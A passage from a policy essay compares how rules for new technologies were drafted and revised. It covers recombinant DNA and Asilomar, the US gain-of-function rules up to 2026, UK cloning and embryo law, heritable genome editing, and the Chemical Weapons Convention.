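Evidence soon began to support looser rules. In 1977 specialists in gut bacteria met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to turn the laboratory strain of *E. coli* into an epidemic germ. The strain had lived in laboratories for so long that it did badly in the human gut. Working in a P4 facility, NIH scientists then ran the kind of experiment the Berg letter had warned about. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice, which did not catch the virus.

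Biologists had also discovered that animal genes contain stretches of DNA that bacteria can't process, so a bacterium would seldom make a working animal protein by accident. NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially at the end of 1978 and several times after that. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest levels of containment.

Critics thought NIH was relaxing its rules too fast, because the polyoma experiments tested only one virus and a result from a weakened laboratory strain might not apply to other hosts. Still, the relaxation has largely proved justified. Recombinant DNA has become a routine tool, and no known epidemic has come from the accidental hazards that Berg and colleagues described.

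### Whether Asilomar succeeded

In a 2008 *Nature* essay in the series *Meetings that changed the world*, Berg argued that scientists won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that they had since done countless experiments without a reported incident. But he doubted that the approach would work as well for newer disputes, because most of the relevant scientists in 1975 worked at public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors work for companies.

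Within a few years, Watson came to regard the whole alarm as a mistake that had wasted time and money.

Historians have mostly asked instead who got to decide. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the Cambridge panel, traced in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982) how a broad social debate narrowed to a technical one about containment. In *Molecular Politics* (1994), Susan Wright argued that new evidence only partly explained the loosening of the rules, which also owed much to commercial competition and scientists' wish to avoid legislation. J. Benjamin Hurlbut, in *Remembering the Future* (2015), objected to using Asilomar as a model because it leaves scientists to decide which risks deserve attention and everyone else to react.

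These judgements are more compatible than they look. Asilomar handled uncertain accident risks well, because the delay was short, the rules were strict at first, and NIH loosened them after tests. The safety record alone is weaker evidence than Berg suggests, because if the hazards were always tiny, the record would have been clean without any rules. The conference also made little attempt to decide what society wants from the technology.

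### The ferret experiments and the 2014 pause

The second dispute began in 2011 with H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, wanted to know whether it could become transmissible through the air. They used ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as humans do. Fouchier's team introduced three mutations and then passed the virus from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air between cages. Kawaoka's team put a mutated H5 gene into the flu strain behind the 2009 pandemic, and the resulting virus also spread through the air between ferrets.

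Supporters said the results would help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds and prepare vaccines. Opponents replied that scientists could learn much of this from safer experiments, such as those on isolated viral proteins, and that a leak could start a pandemic. A US advisory board first asked the journals to leave out key details, then changed its mind after the teams revised their papers. Flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. They resumed in January 2013, and the government released new policies on risky pathogen research the following month, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

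On October 17, 2014, the government went further and paused new funding. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* attributes the decision to a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. The pause covered projects that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily in mammals. It was to last until the government adopted a new policy.

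The White House also asked scientists already doing such work to stop, which left many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. One reason was that the pause applied to any influenza virus, including mild strains, as the U.S. government confirmed in an official Q&A. NIH later allowed some of the halted projects to continue, including work on adapting MERS to mice so that scientists could test treatments.

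The official wording of the pause covered projects that a scientist should expect to make a virus more dangerous, even if no one intended that result. This test was also easy to misread. The Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* describes the pause as covering projects whose "intent" is to make a virus more dangerous.

### Five definitions in twelve years

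The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing such projects before funding them. The framework covered work "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. The pathogen had to be likely both to spread uncontrollably among people and to be highly virulent. Klotz and Koblentz, two members of an arms-control group's scientific panel, thought the framework's principles were reasonable but its review process was too weak.

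The covid pandemic exposed a gap in that definition. Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported that critics saw the pandemic as a reason to oversee a broader set of viruses, because the coronavirus had killed only a tiny fraction of the people it infected. A virus that kills one in 200 of the people it infects may not count as highly virulent, but it can still kill millions if it infects nearly everyone.

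The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) lowered that bar to "moderate to severe disease and/or mortality" and created two categories. Category 1 covered listed pathogens and toxins and nine kinds of result, such as drug resistance or an ability to infect new species. Category 2 covered work that could produce or enhance a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and required an extra layer of review. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) noted that the policy covered more experiments than before but fewer than an earlier proposal. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter controls, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024).

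The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. One day earlier, the White House's executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called existing oversight insufficient. It gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials took 441 days. In the meantime, the order's own, broader definition applied. It covered research on an infectious agent or toxin that could cause disease by "enhancing its pathogenicity or increasing its transmissibility", wording that NIH repeated in a June 2025 notice quoted in the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

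The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, published on July 20, 2026, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research." The 2017 and 2024 rules had mainly required extra review.

| Rule | Test for covered work | Pathogens | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | "reasonably anticipated" to make a virus spread better or cause worse disease in mammals | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | No new federal funding |
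| 2017 framework | "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen | Those likely to spread uncontrollably and be highly virulent | Review before funding |
| 2024 policy | "reasonably anticipated" to produce a listed result | Listed agents, plus any that could cause a pandemic | Review, at two levels |
| 2025 executive order | Could cause disease by "enhancing its pathogenicity" or its spread | Any infectious agent or toxin | Suspension or termination |
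| 2026 policy | "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" a listed result | Any biological agent | Ban on federal funding |

### Why both sides dispute a test of anticipated results

Gain-of-function rules have to consider an experiment's expected result, not just its procedure, because the same procedure can be harmless or dangerous. Growing a virus in a new type of cell is a routine step in making some vaccines, but it can also adapt the virus to a new host. Someone therefore has to predict the result in advance, which is difficult because scientists usually run experiments to learn something they don't know.

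People who want stricter rules see a loophole, and a dispute over NIH-funded research in Wuhan, China, shows how it could work. Scientists there put spike proteins from newly found bat coronaviruses onto a related virus, and in one experiment the altered virus made mice sicker than the original had. NIH told Congress in 2021 that the 2017 framework had not applied, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect humans, and that the sicker mice were an unexpected result. If unexpected results fall outside the rule, it covers less research when researchers foresee less. The first prediction is also made by the applicant and the funder, who both want the project to go ahead.

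Many virologists worry instead that the rules will cover too much research. Viruses mutate whenever they reproduce, so a cautious official could say that almost any experiment might produce a more dangerous strain. In 2025 the government paused 40 projects under the broader test, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The 2024 policy had deliberately left the tuberculosis bacterium off its list of covered agents. Some of the paused projects studied antibodies and had no direct connection with making a pathogen more dangerous.

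Drafters have tried to fix this by stating how likely the result must be. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the 2017 framework for never explaining "reasonably anticipated". The 2024 policy defined the phrase to mean that experts in the field would expect the result with "non-trivial likelihood", and excluded results that were "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

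That is clearer, but it still includes no number. Suppose an experiment has a 2% chance of producing a virus that spreads through the air. One reviewer could call this chance "non-trivial" and another "highly unlikely". If 50 laboratories each ran such an experiment, the chance that at least one would produce the virus is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A reviewer who judges one project at a time could approve all 50 without noticing the combined risk.

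The 2026 policy keeps the phrase "non-trivial likelihood" but uses it for a lower tier, potential dangerous gain-of-function research. An independent board must review such work before the government can fund it. The ban applies if there is a "substantial risk" of a listed result, but the policy does not define "substantial risk". The consequences must also be potentially serious for society, and a footnote adds that reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical treatments. A scientist therefore has to judge how likely a result is, how bad it would be and how useful the research is before knowing whether the research is forbidden.

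The word "achieves" closes the Wuhan loophole, because an experiment becomes forbidden as soon as it produces a forbidden result, even unexpectedly. The scientist must then stop at once and report the result within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to up to five years of ineligibility for federal life-sciences funding. This is a sensible fix, but it only helps after the dangerous organism exists.

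*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the federal health preparedness agency ASPR, calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Few outside experts seem to agree. Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that implementation could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology objected that it could stop work needed for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Lipsitch's comment is the most telling because he wants strict rules. Several AI bills raise the same difficulty by banning work that "could lead to"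 a forbidden result.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The 2026 policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one place and 180 days in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes with entries up to November 16, still described the NIH guidance as something to watch for. Projects that NIH flagged in 2025 remain paused until NIH issues the guidance, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

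The delay has frustrated both people who wanted a ban and people who feared one. In September 2025, after the first deadline had passed, Reason (2025) reported complaints that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology. A broad definition without instructions can stop a tuberculosis project while leaving critics convinced that the most dangerous work continues.

Compliance depends mainly on what scientists report about their own work. They must state in writing whether it falls under the policy, and their institution must certify the application. The new review board may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered. Institutions that receive federal money must also report relevant work funded by other sources. Laboratories that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and according to the policy, stopping all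 such research would require a new law.

One part of the ban covers the creation of mirror organisms, which nobody has made yet. These are microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules, and some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise them. The definition is much easier to apply than others in the policy, because a microbe's molecules either have the usual orientation or they don't. But scientists still disagree about whether a ban is justified this early, as 虎嗅网 reported.

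### Why one set of rules settled and the other did not

Both cases used much the same tools: a voluntary halt, conditions on federal grants, local review committees and a national advisory body. Politics partly explains why they turned out differently. Scientists soon used recombinant DNA to produce human insulin, which gave patients and companies a reason to want looser rules. Gain-of-function research became part of the argument over the origin of covid, and its practical benefits are harder to identify.

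But the hazards also differed in how well scientists could test them. The main fear about recombinant DNA was that ordinary experiments would accidentally produce something dangerous. NIH could check this with mice and weakened bacteria, and a reassuring result applied to thousands of similar experiments. In the most disputed gain-of-function work, scientists are trying to produce the dangerous result. Weakening the virus often defeats the purpose of the experiment, and nobody can ethically test whether a virus that spreads among ferrets would spread among people.

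A clean record is less reassuring for the same reason. If 300 projects finish without an accident, the usual statistical rule puts the upper limit on the risk at about 3/300, or 1% per project. Most people would accept that risk from a bacterium that might give a few people stomach trouble, but not from a virus that could start a pandemic. Showing that the risk from such a virus is acceptably low would take far more projects than anyone is likely to run. Evidence could therefore settle the recombinant DNA dispute within a few years, while both sides of the gain-of-function dispute can look at the same record and keep their positions.

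The form of the rules also affected how easily they could be revised. The 1976 guidelines sorted experiments mainly by the source of the DNA, which a committee could check beforehand, and assigned each to a level of containment. When the evidence improved, NIH could move a class of experiments down a level without reopening the whole debate. A rule based on whether a result is "reasonably anticipated" has no such levels, so officials who want to loosen or tighten it have to change the definition, which restarts the argument about what the rule covers.

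Even the recombinant DNA rules are still being revised. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy on all biohazards, including natural pathogens, while reducing paperwork for low-risk research. The draft would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH money, including projects NIH does not fund. Unlike the 1977 Cambridge ordinance, it would not bind companies that take no NIH money.

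## Embryo law: cloning and genome editing banned before anyone could do them

Several countries have outlawed ways of making a baby before anyone had tried them. Britain restricted human cloning in 1990, six years before the birth of the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. A 1997 European treaty banned inherited changes to the human genome well before scientists had a practical tool for making them. Unlike the moratoria on laboratory research, these rules had no end date, and some carried prison terms.

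No one is known to have produced a cloned child. At least three children with edited genomes have been born, all in China, which had rules against the practice but no specific criminal law. In Britain, a court ruled that the restrictions on cloning didn't apply to cloned embryos, but the restrictions ultimately survived.

### A definition tied to fertilisation

After the first birth from in vitro fertilisation (IVF) in 1978, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock how the law should treat embryos outside the body. Parliament turned much of the committee's advice into the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*. The Act barred anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence from a new regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA). No licence could allow anyone to keep an embryo for more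 than 14 days after egg and sperm were mixed.

The Act's reach therefore depended on its definition of an embryo, which was "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". This worked in 1990, when fertilisation was the only known way to make a human embryo.

The drafters also addressed cloning, by prohibiting "replacing a nucleus of a cell of an embryo" with a nucleus from a person or another embryo. But in 1996 scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep by a different method, cell nuclear replacement. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all the genes, from an unfertilised egg, then fused the egg with a cell from an adult sheep's udder and used chemical signals to start its development. They needed 277 attempts to get one lamb, according to *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* (Pattinson and Kind, 2017).

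This involved no sperm and no fertilisation, so the definition seemed not to apply. Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains that the prohibition seemed not to apply either, because it covered transfer into a cell of an embryo and the scientists had used an egg. Pattinson and Kind add that scientists fuse the whole donor cell with the egg rather than taking the nucleus out of it. The judges in the later court case missed this detail, but teenagers used it when they re-argued the case in a mock trial after a lecture from an expert.

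### The High Court reads the Act literally

Ministers and the HFEA assumed that the Act still applied. A 1998 official report, quoted in The Independent's *Cloning of babies can go ahead, court rules*, said they had taken legal advice and were content that it did. The HFEA announced that it would not license anyone to clone a baby. So the ban on reproductive cloning was only a regulator's refusal to issue licences, and it would fail if cloned embryos didn't need a licence.

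The Pro-Life Alliance, which opposed cloning and any destructive use of embryos, asked the courts to rule that existing law didn't cover cloned embryos. The group hoped that leaving them unregulated would force Parliament to ban all cloning, including for research.

On November 15, 2001, Mr Justice Crane agreed with the Alliance in the High Court. A cloned embryo does not come from fertilisation, so it could not be an embryo "where fertilisation is complete", according to a summary of *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001). Crane thought the government had a "powerful case" for interpreting the Act by its purpose, but he would not infer that Parliament had covered embryos made in other ways. The ruling left anyone in Britain free to clone a human embryo without a licence and try to bring it to birth.

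Parliament closed part of the gap in 19 days with the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*, which made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation". The health minister Hazel Blears told MPs that the government had avoided naming techniques so that the ban would cover methods people still thought impossible (Hansard, *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*). She defended the haste by pointing out that people from overseas had said they would come to Britain to clone a baby.

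Several MPs thought the bill was too narrow. It did not cover embryos sent abroad or placed in an animal or an artificial womb, and it left research on cloned embryos unregulated. Blears accepted that the government would have to return to these problems if it lost its appeal.

### The appeal courts read it for its purpose

The government won in the Court of Appeal in January 2002. In *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the court held that it could strain the words of a statute if the reading was viable and plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention. It read the definition as if it included the phrase "if it is produced by fertilisation", so the requirement of complete fertilisation applied only to embryos made that way.

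The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reached the same result in March 2003, in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*, but by a different argument. Both courts used purposive interpretation, which means reading the words of an Act in light of what Parliament was trying to achieve. Lord Bingham began with the Act's purpose of protecting live human embryos outside the body. In 1990 Parliament knew of only one way to make them, so it could not have meant to distinguish embryos made by fertilisation from those made in other ways. He therefore read the words "where fertilisation is complete" as setting the time when protection began rather than limiting which embryos were protected.

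Bingham also relied on an earlier test for new inventions. A court may extend an Act to something new if it belongs to the "same genus of facts" as the things Parliament had in mind, or if the Act has a clear purpose that only the extension can fulfil. A cloned embryo met both conditions. But Bingham acknowledged that a court can't apply an Act about dogs to cats.

The Alliance also argued that if cloned embryos were embryos, the ban on replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell must forbid cloning. The judges read this clause literally and reasoned that no embryo exists until the new nucleus is in place, so cloning does not replace the nucleus of an embryo. A critic in Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* objected that Parliament had plainly meant to ban cloning, and it is awkward that the judges considered Parliament's purpose when reading one clause but not the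 other. Pattinson and Kind suggest that the two readings can be reconciled because the Act gave embryos a special status, and replacing an embryo's nucleus destroys an embryo, whereas making an embryo from an egg does not.

Most academic commentators thought the Act did not cover cloned embryos, according to Pattinson and Kind. Kelly (2024), in *Applying Laws Across Time*, says the judges rewrote the definition while claiming to interpret it. That seems right as a matter of language, since ignoring four words changes a statute as much as adding words does. The result was still better than leaving cloned embryos without any rules until Parliament passed another Act.

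But the ruling left two gaps in the law. The 14-day limit ran from the mixing of egg and sperm, which never happens in cloning. The Act also required consent from people who gave eggs or sperm, but not from people whose skin cells were used for cloning. The HFEA had to fill both gaps through licence conditions.

### When courts won't rescue a definition

Legislators can't count on judges to extend an old statute to new technology. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court refused to treat digital editions as "newspapers" under a tax exemption from 1972, although the publisher argued that the purpose was the same. Kelly quotes another scholar's view that it is "well nigh impossible to predict" when judges will treat an old statute as if Parliament had amended it.

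Criminal cases are riskier still, because courts traditionally give a defendant the benefit of a genuine doubt about what a criminal statute covers. People should be able to find out what is a crime before they act. *Quintavalle* was about a regulator's powers, and nobody faced prison, but the same definition determined who was committing a crime, because working on an embryo without a licence was an offence.

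If a scientist had cloned an embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, the later rulings would have meant that the work had been criminal all along, because court decisions normally apply to the past as well as the future. But a criminal court would have had good reason to hesitate before convicting.

The difference is one of degree, because British judges sometimes update criminal statutes. In 1997 the House of Lords upheld the convictions of men whose stalking had caused psychiatric illness, under an 1861 Act that refers to "bodily harm". But Kelly points out that the meaning of "bodily" had changed as doctors learned more about the brain. Nobody had started to use "fertilisation" to mean cloning. A bill that attached prison terms to an outdated definition of self-improving AI would have the same weakness.

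### The repair of 2008

After the ruling, Emily Jackson, a law lecturer and HFEA member, warned in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning* that the wording of the 1990 Act might in time be strained "beyond breaking point". Five years later, Parliament replaced much of that wording through the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*.

| Subject | 1990 wording | 2008 wording |
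|---|---|---|
| What counts as an embryo | A live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete", or an egg being fertilised | A live human embryo, or an egg undergoing fertilisation or "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo" |
| Start of the 14 days | When egg and sperm are mixed | When the process of creating the embryo began |
| What may go into a womb | Any human embryo, if a licence allows it | Only a "permitted embryo" |
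| Adapting to new science | No power to widen the definition | Ministers may add to the definition by regulation |

The third and most important change was that the 2008 Act describes what is allowed and forbids the rest. The 1990 prohibition had named a forbidden technique, and scientists then found another. Under the 2008 Act, a permitted embryo comes from an egg from a woman's ovaries and sperm from a man's testes, and nobody has altered its DNA. This rules out cloning, so Parliament repealed the emergency law of 2001. It also ruled out genome editing four years before scientists showed that they could program CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise tool for cutting DNA, to cut where they chose.

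Even this wording has a gap. Scientists can now use stem cells to grow embryo models, structures that closely resemble early embryos. The 2008 Act forbids placing "an embryo other than a permitted embryo" in a woman. *Regulating embryo models in the UK* points out that if a model is not legally an embryo, the ban does not cover it. Doctors would have strong professional reasons not to implant one, and ministers may be able to close the gap by adding models to the legal definition of an embryo.

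### Mitochondrial donation and delegated rules

The 2008 Act let ministers make exceptions by regulation, but only for specified processes designed to prevent "serious mitochondrial disease". Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry a little DNA of their own. Children inherit this DNA from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. Researchers in Newcastle were developing a way to move the parents' nuclear DNA from a fertilised egg with faulty mitochondria into a donor's fertilised egg with healthy ones. Without an exception, the resulting embryo would not count as permitted.

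This is delegated rule-making, in which Parliament sets the purpose and limits in an Act and ministers fill in the details once there is more evidence. Here both Houses also had to approve the regulations, but could not amend them. The HFEA arranged several scientific reviews and a public consultation. In February 2015 the Commons voted in favour by 382 to 128 and the Lords by 280 to 48. The regulations allow two techniques, and the HFEA must approve each patient's treatment separately. It announced the first approval in 2017.

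In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that seven of the 22 women treated had given birth to eight babies, and another was pregnant. All the babies were healthy at birth. Six had at least 95% less faulty mitochondrial DNA than the mother's own fertilised egg, and the other two had 77% to 88% less. These results are encouraging, but the group is small, and doctors will have to follow the children for years to learn whether the remaining faulty DNA causes health problems.

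Even with delegation, more than six years passed between the Act and the regulations. But by then Parliament could debate a particular technique using evidence about it, without reopening the general ban. Ministers can't extend the exception to editing nuclear genes, which would need a new Act.

### Why the bans on cloning have held

Some countries avoided Britain's trouble by banning a result instead of a technique. *Variations and voids* (2004) cites a Spanish law from before Dolly that covered cloning and "any other procedure capable of originating several identical human beings". A Council of Europe protocol on cloning likewise forbids creating a person who shares "the same nuclear gene set" with someone else. The word "nuclear" matters because a clone made the way Dolly was also gets mitochondrial DNA from the egg, and so is not quite identical to the original.

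A study of 30 countries in 2004 found none that permitted reproductive cloning, though 13 either allowed cloning for research or had not clearly banned it. Scientists have since obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos and have cloned more than 20 species of mammal, so a lack of knowledge no longer fully explains why there are no cloned children.

The law probably deserves only part of the credit. Cloning still fails often enough to make trying it in humans reckless, and it offers most parents nothing they want, so few people have much reason to break the ban. Pattinson and Kind expect the near-universal condemnation of human cloning to face serious political challenge if cloning ever becomes as safe as IVF.

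### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo in a way that later generations inherit. Article 13 of the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine that opened for signature in 1997, allows changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not "to introduce any modification in the genome of any descendants". The article names no technique, so it applied to CRISPR without amendment. Because the ban depends on the aim, a treatment that altered a patient's sperm by accident would not violate it.

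The treaty's limited reach is a bigger problem than its wording, because it binds only states that ratify it. Britain and Germany never signed it, and China and the United States are not parties either.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited with CRISPR. The edits were meant to disable CCR5, a gene whose protein HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection safely by washing the sperm. The edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. Another woman later gave birth to a third edited child.

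Chinese health ministry rules from 2003 forbade this but carried no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with the general offence of practising medicine without a licence. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted all three and sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan. The team had forged ethics documents, and no regulator seems to have detected the project before journalists reported it.

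China created the offence it had lacked only after the three gene-edited children had been born. Since March 2021, anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal faces up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. Including animals covers a gap that British MPs had complained about in 2001.

The United States has no federal criminal law against heritable editing. Instead, since December 2015 Congress has attached a condition, known as a rider, to the budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Normally a company may begin a human trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, unless the agency objects. The rider forbids the FDA to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with an intentional heritable change and treats the application as never received, so the 30-day period never starts.

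This measure is an easy way to block clinical trials, but it lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it, and it can't stop people from going abroad. In 2016 a New York team announced a birth after mitochondrial donation. The team had made the embryo in the United States and implanted it in Mexico.

The rider, the Chinese offence and Britain's rule on permitted embryos were still in force at the start of 2026, but private investors had become interested in embryo editing. In 2025 two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced plans to work on editing embryos to prevent inherited disease. Preventive had raised about $30 million, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not try to produce a baby unless its research shows that editing is safe. In May 2025 three scientific and industry bodies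 for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

The bans on editing will probably be harder to maintain than the bans on cloning. Few couples need editing for medical reasons, because most of those who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their IVF embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. But many more parents might want editing if it could ever lower their child's risk of heart disease or raise their child's IQ, and a country that allowed it could attract customers from countries that don't.

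## Arms treaties: chemical weapons and blinding lasers

A national ban can't stop people from doing what it forbids abroad, which is one reason states write treaties. Two arms treaties from the 1990s cover weapons that nobody had made, or that no army had widely adopted, at the time. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans all chemical weapons, including ones nobody has invented yet, and provides for factory inspections. A 1995 protocol on blinding lasers bans one narrow type of weapon and doesn't provide for inspections.

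Governments have used chemical weapons several times since 1997, but no army is known to have used the banned kind of laser. The laser treaty has the better record even though it has no inspectors, probably because armies had little use for the weapon.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. It therefore avoids the problem with Britain's 1990 embryo law, which defined embryos by the only way people could then make them, leaving a gap that cloning soon exposed.

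That definition includes many useful substances, so the ban depends on what people intend to do with them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, publishes the treaty's definitions. Under Article II, a toxic chemical or one of its ingredients is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity; and law enforcement.

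Whether a chemical legally counts as a weapon depends on what its owner intends to do with it, but its type and quantity give outsiders some evidence of intent. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some pen inks and is also one chemical step from mustard gas. An ink company that uses 20 tonnes a year and stores 10 would not raise suspicion. If it stored 500 tonnes and had few customers, the quantity would suggest another purpose. If a company claimed to need sarin for ink, the type of chemical would be enough to discredit the claim, because no industry uses sarin.

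The Convention also bans developing chemical weapons, so it applies to a new poison as soon as someone starts turning it into a weapon. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company reported that they had made a drug-discovery AI look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000. Some were new and, by its predictions, deadlier than known nerve agents, but it was already illegal to make any of them as a weapon.

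The weak point of the Chemical Weapons Convention is its list of permitted purposes, which includes law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an opioid gas, which killed more than 120 of the hostages. Russia could call this law enforcement. Member states decided only in 2021, by 85 votes to 10 with 33 abstentions, that the exemption does not allow police to spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

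### Lists for the inspectors

Inspectors can't visit every place that keeps a toxic chemical. The Convention therefore has three lists, called schedules, which determine who must report and who must admit inspectors, but not what is illegal.

| Group | Example | Who must report | Who may expect routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | Nearly everyone who makes it, except laboratories making under 100 grams a year | All declared facilities |
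| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol | For most chemicals, plants handling over 1 tonne a year | For most chemicals, plants handling over 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, used in plastics | Plants making over 30 tonnes a year | Plants making over 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Plants making over 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of some riskier types | Plants making over 200 tonnes |

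Each state collects these reports from its companies and sends a declaration to the OPCW every year. Inspectors then visit some of the plants, compare the declaration with the records and equipment, and look for signs that anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals. For outside analysis, they can use a network of laboratories that must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in it, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for student delegates. Before the covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and nearly 5,000 sites were subject to inspection. That averages one visit per site every 20 years, although inspectors go to the riskier plants much more often.

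Members that suspect cheating have a stronger tool, the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. Inspectors have to give only 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country. No state is known to have ever requested one, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and a correct one would require a response.

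Routine inspections work best on weapons that states declare. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, because water companies everywhere need it, but the general purpose criterion still made using it as a weapon illegal. Despite more than a decade of inspections, searchers found 42 aerial bombs from Syria's undeclared programme only after the Assad government fell. The OPCW verified their destruction in August 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

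### Novichok and the limits of a list

Novichoks are nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. A Russian chemist revealed the programme in 1992, but negotiators left the agents off the lists, and governments later avoided discussing them, partly for fear of spreading the recipes. In March 2018 someone used one to try to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it.

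The attack broke the treaty even though the poison was not on any of its lists. The omission mattered for inspection, because a laboratory that made a small amount for a permitted purpose had no specific duty to report it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of Novichoks. Russia's rival proposal also included carbamates, nerve agents that the United States had studied but never turned into weapons (Arms Control Association, *Updating the CWC*).

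In November 2019 member states approved the joint proposal and a version of the Russian one, which put both kinds of agent under the treaty's strictest reporting rules, according to Costanzi Research. The changes took effect for every member on June 7, 2020, 180 days after the OPCW notified them (OPCW (2020)), without needing ratification by any parliament.

Ten weeks later someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that was similar in structure to the newly listed ones but not on the list. The criterion still covered it. A list of structures will always miss some agents, because a chemist can change a few atoms to make a new one.

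Earlier listing probably would not have prevented either attack, because a government that keeps a secret poison for assassinations won't declare it. The lists are more useful for supervising companies and laboratories that intend to obey the law.

### The campaign against blinding lasers

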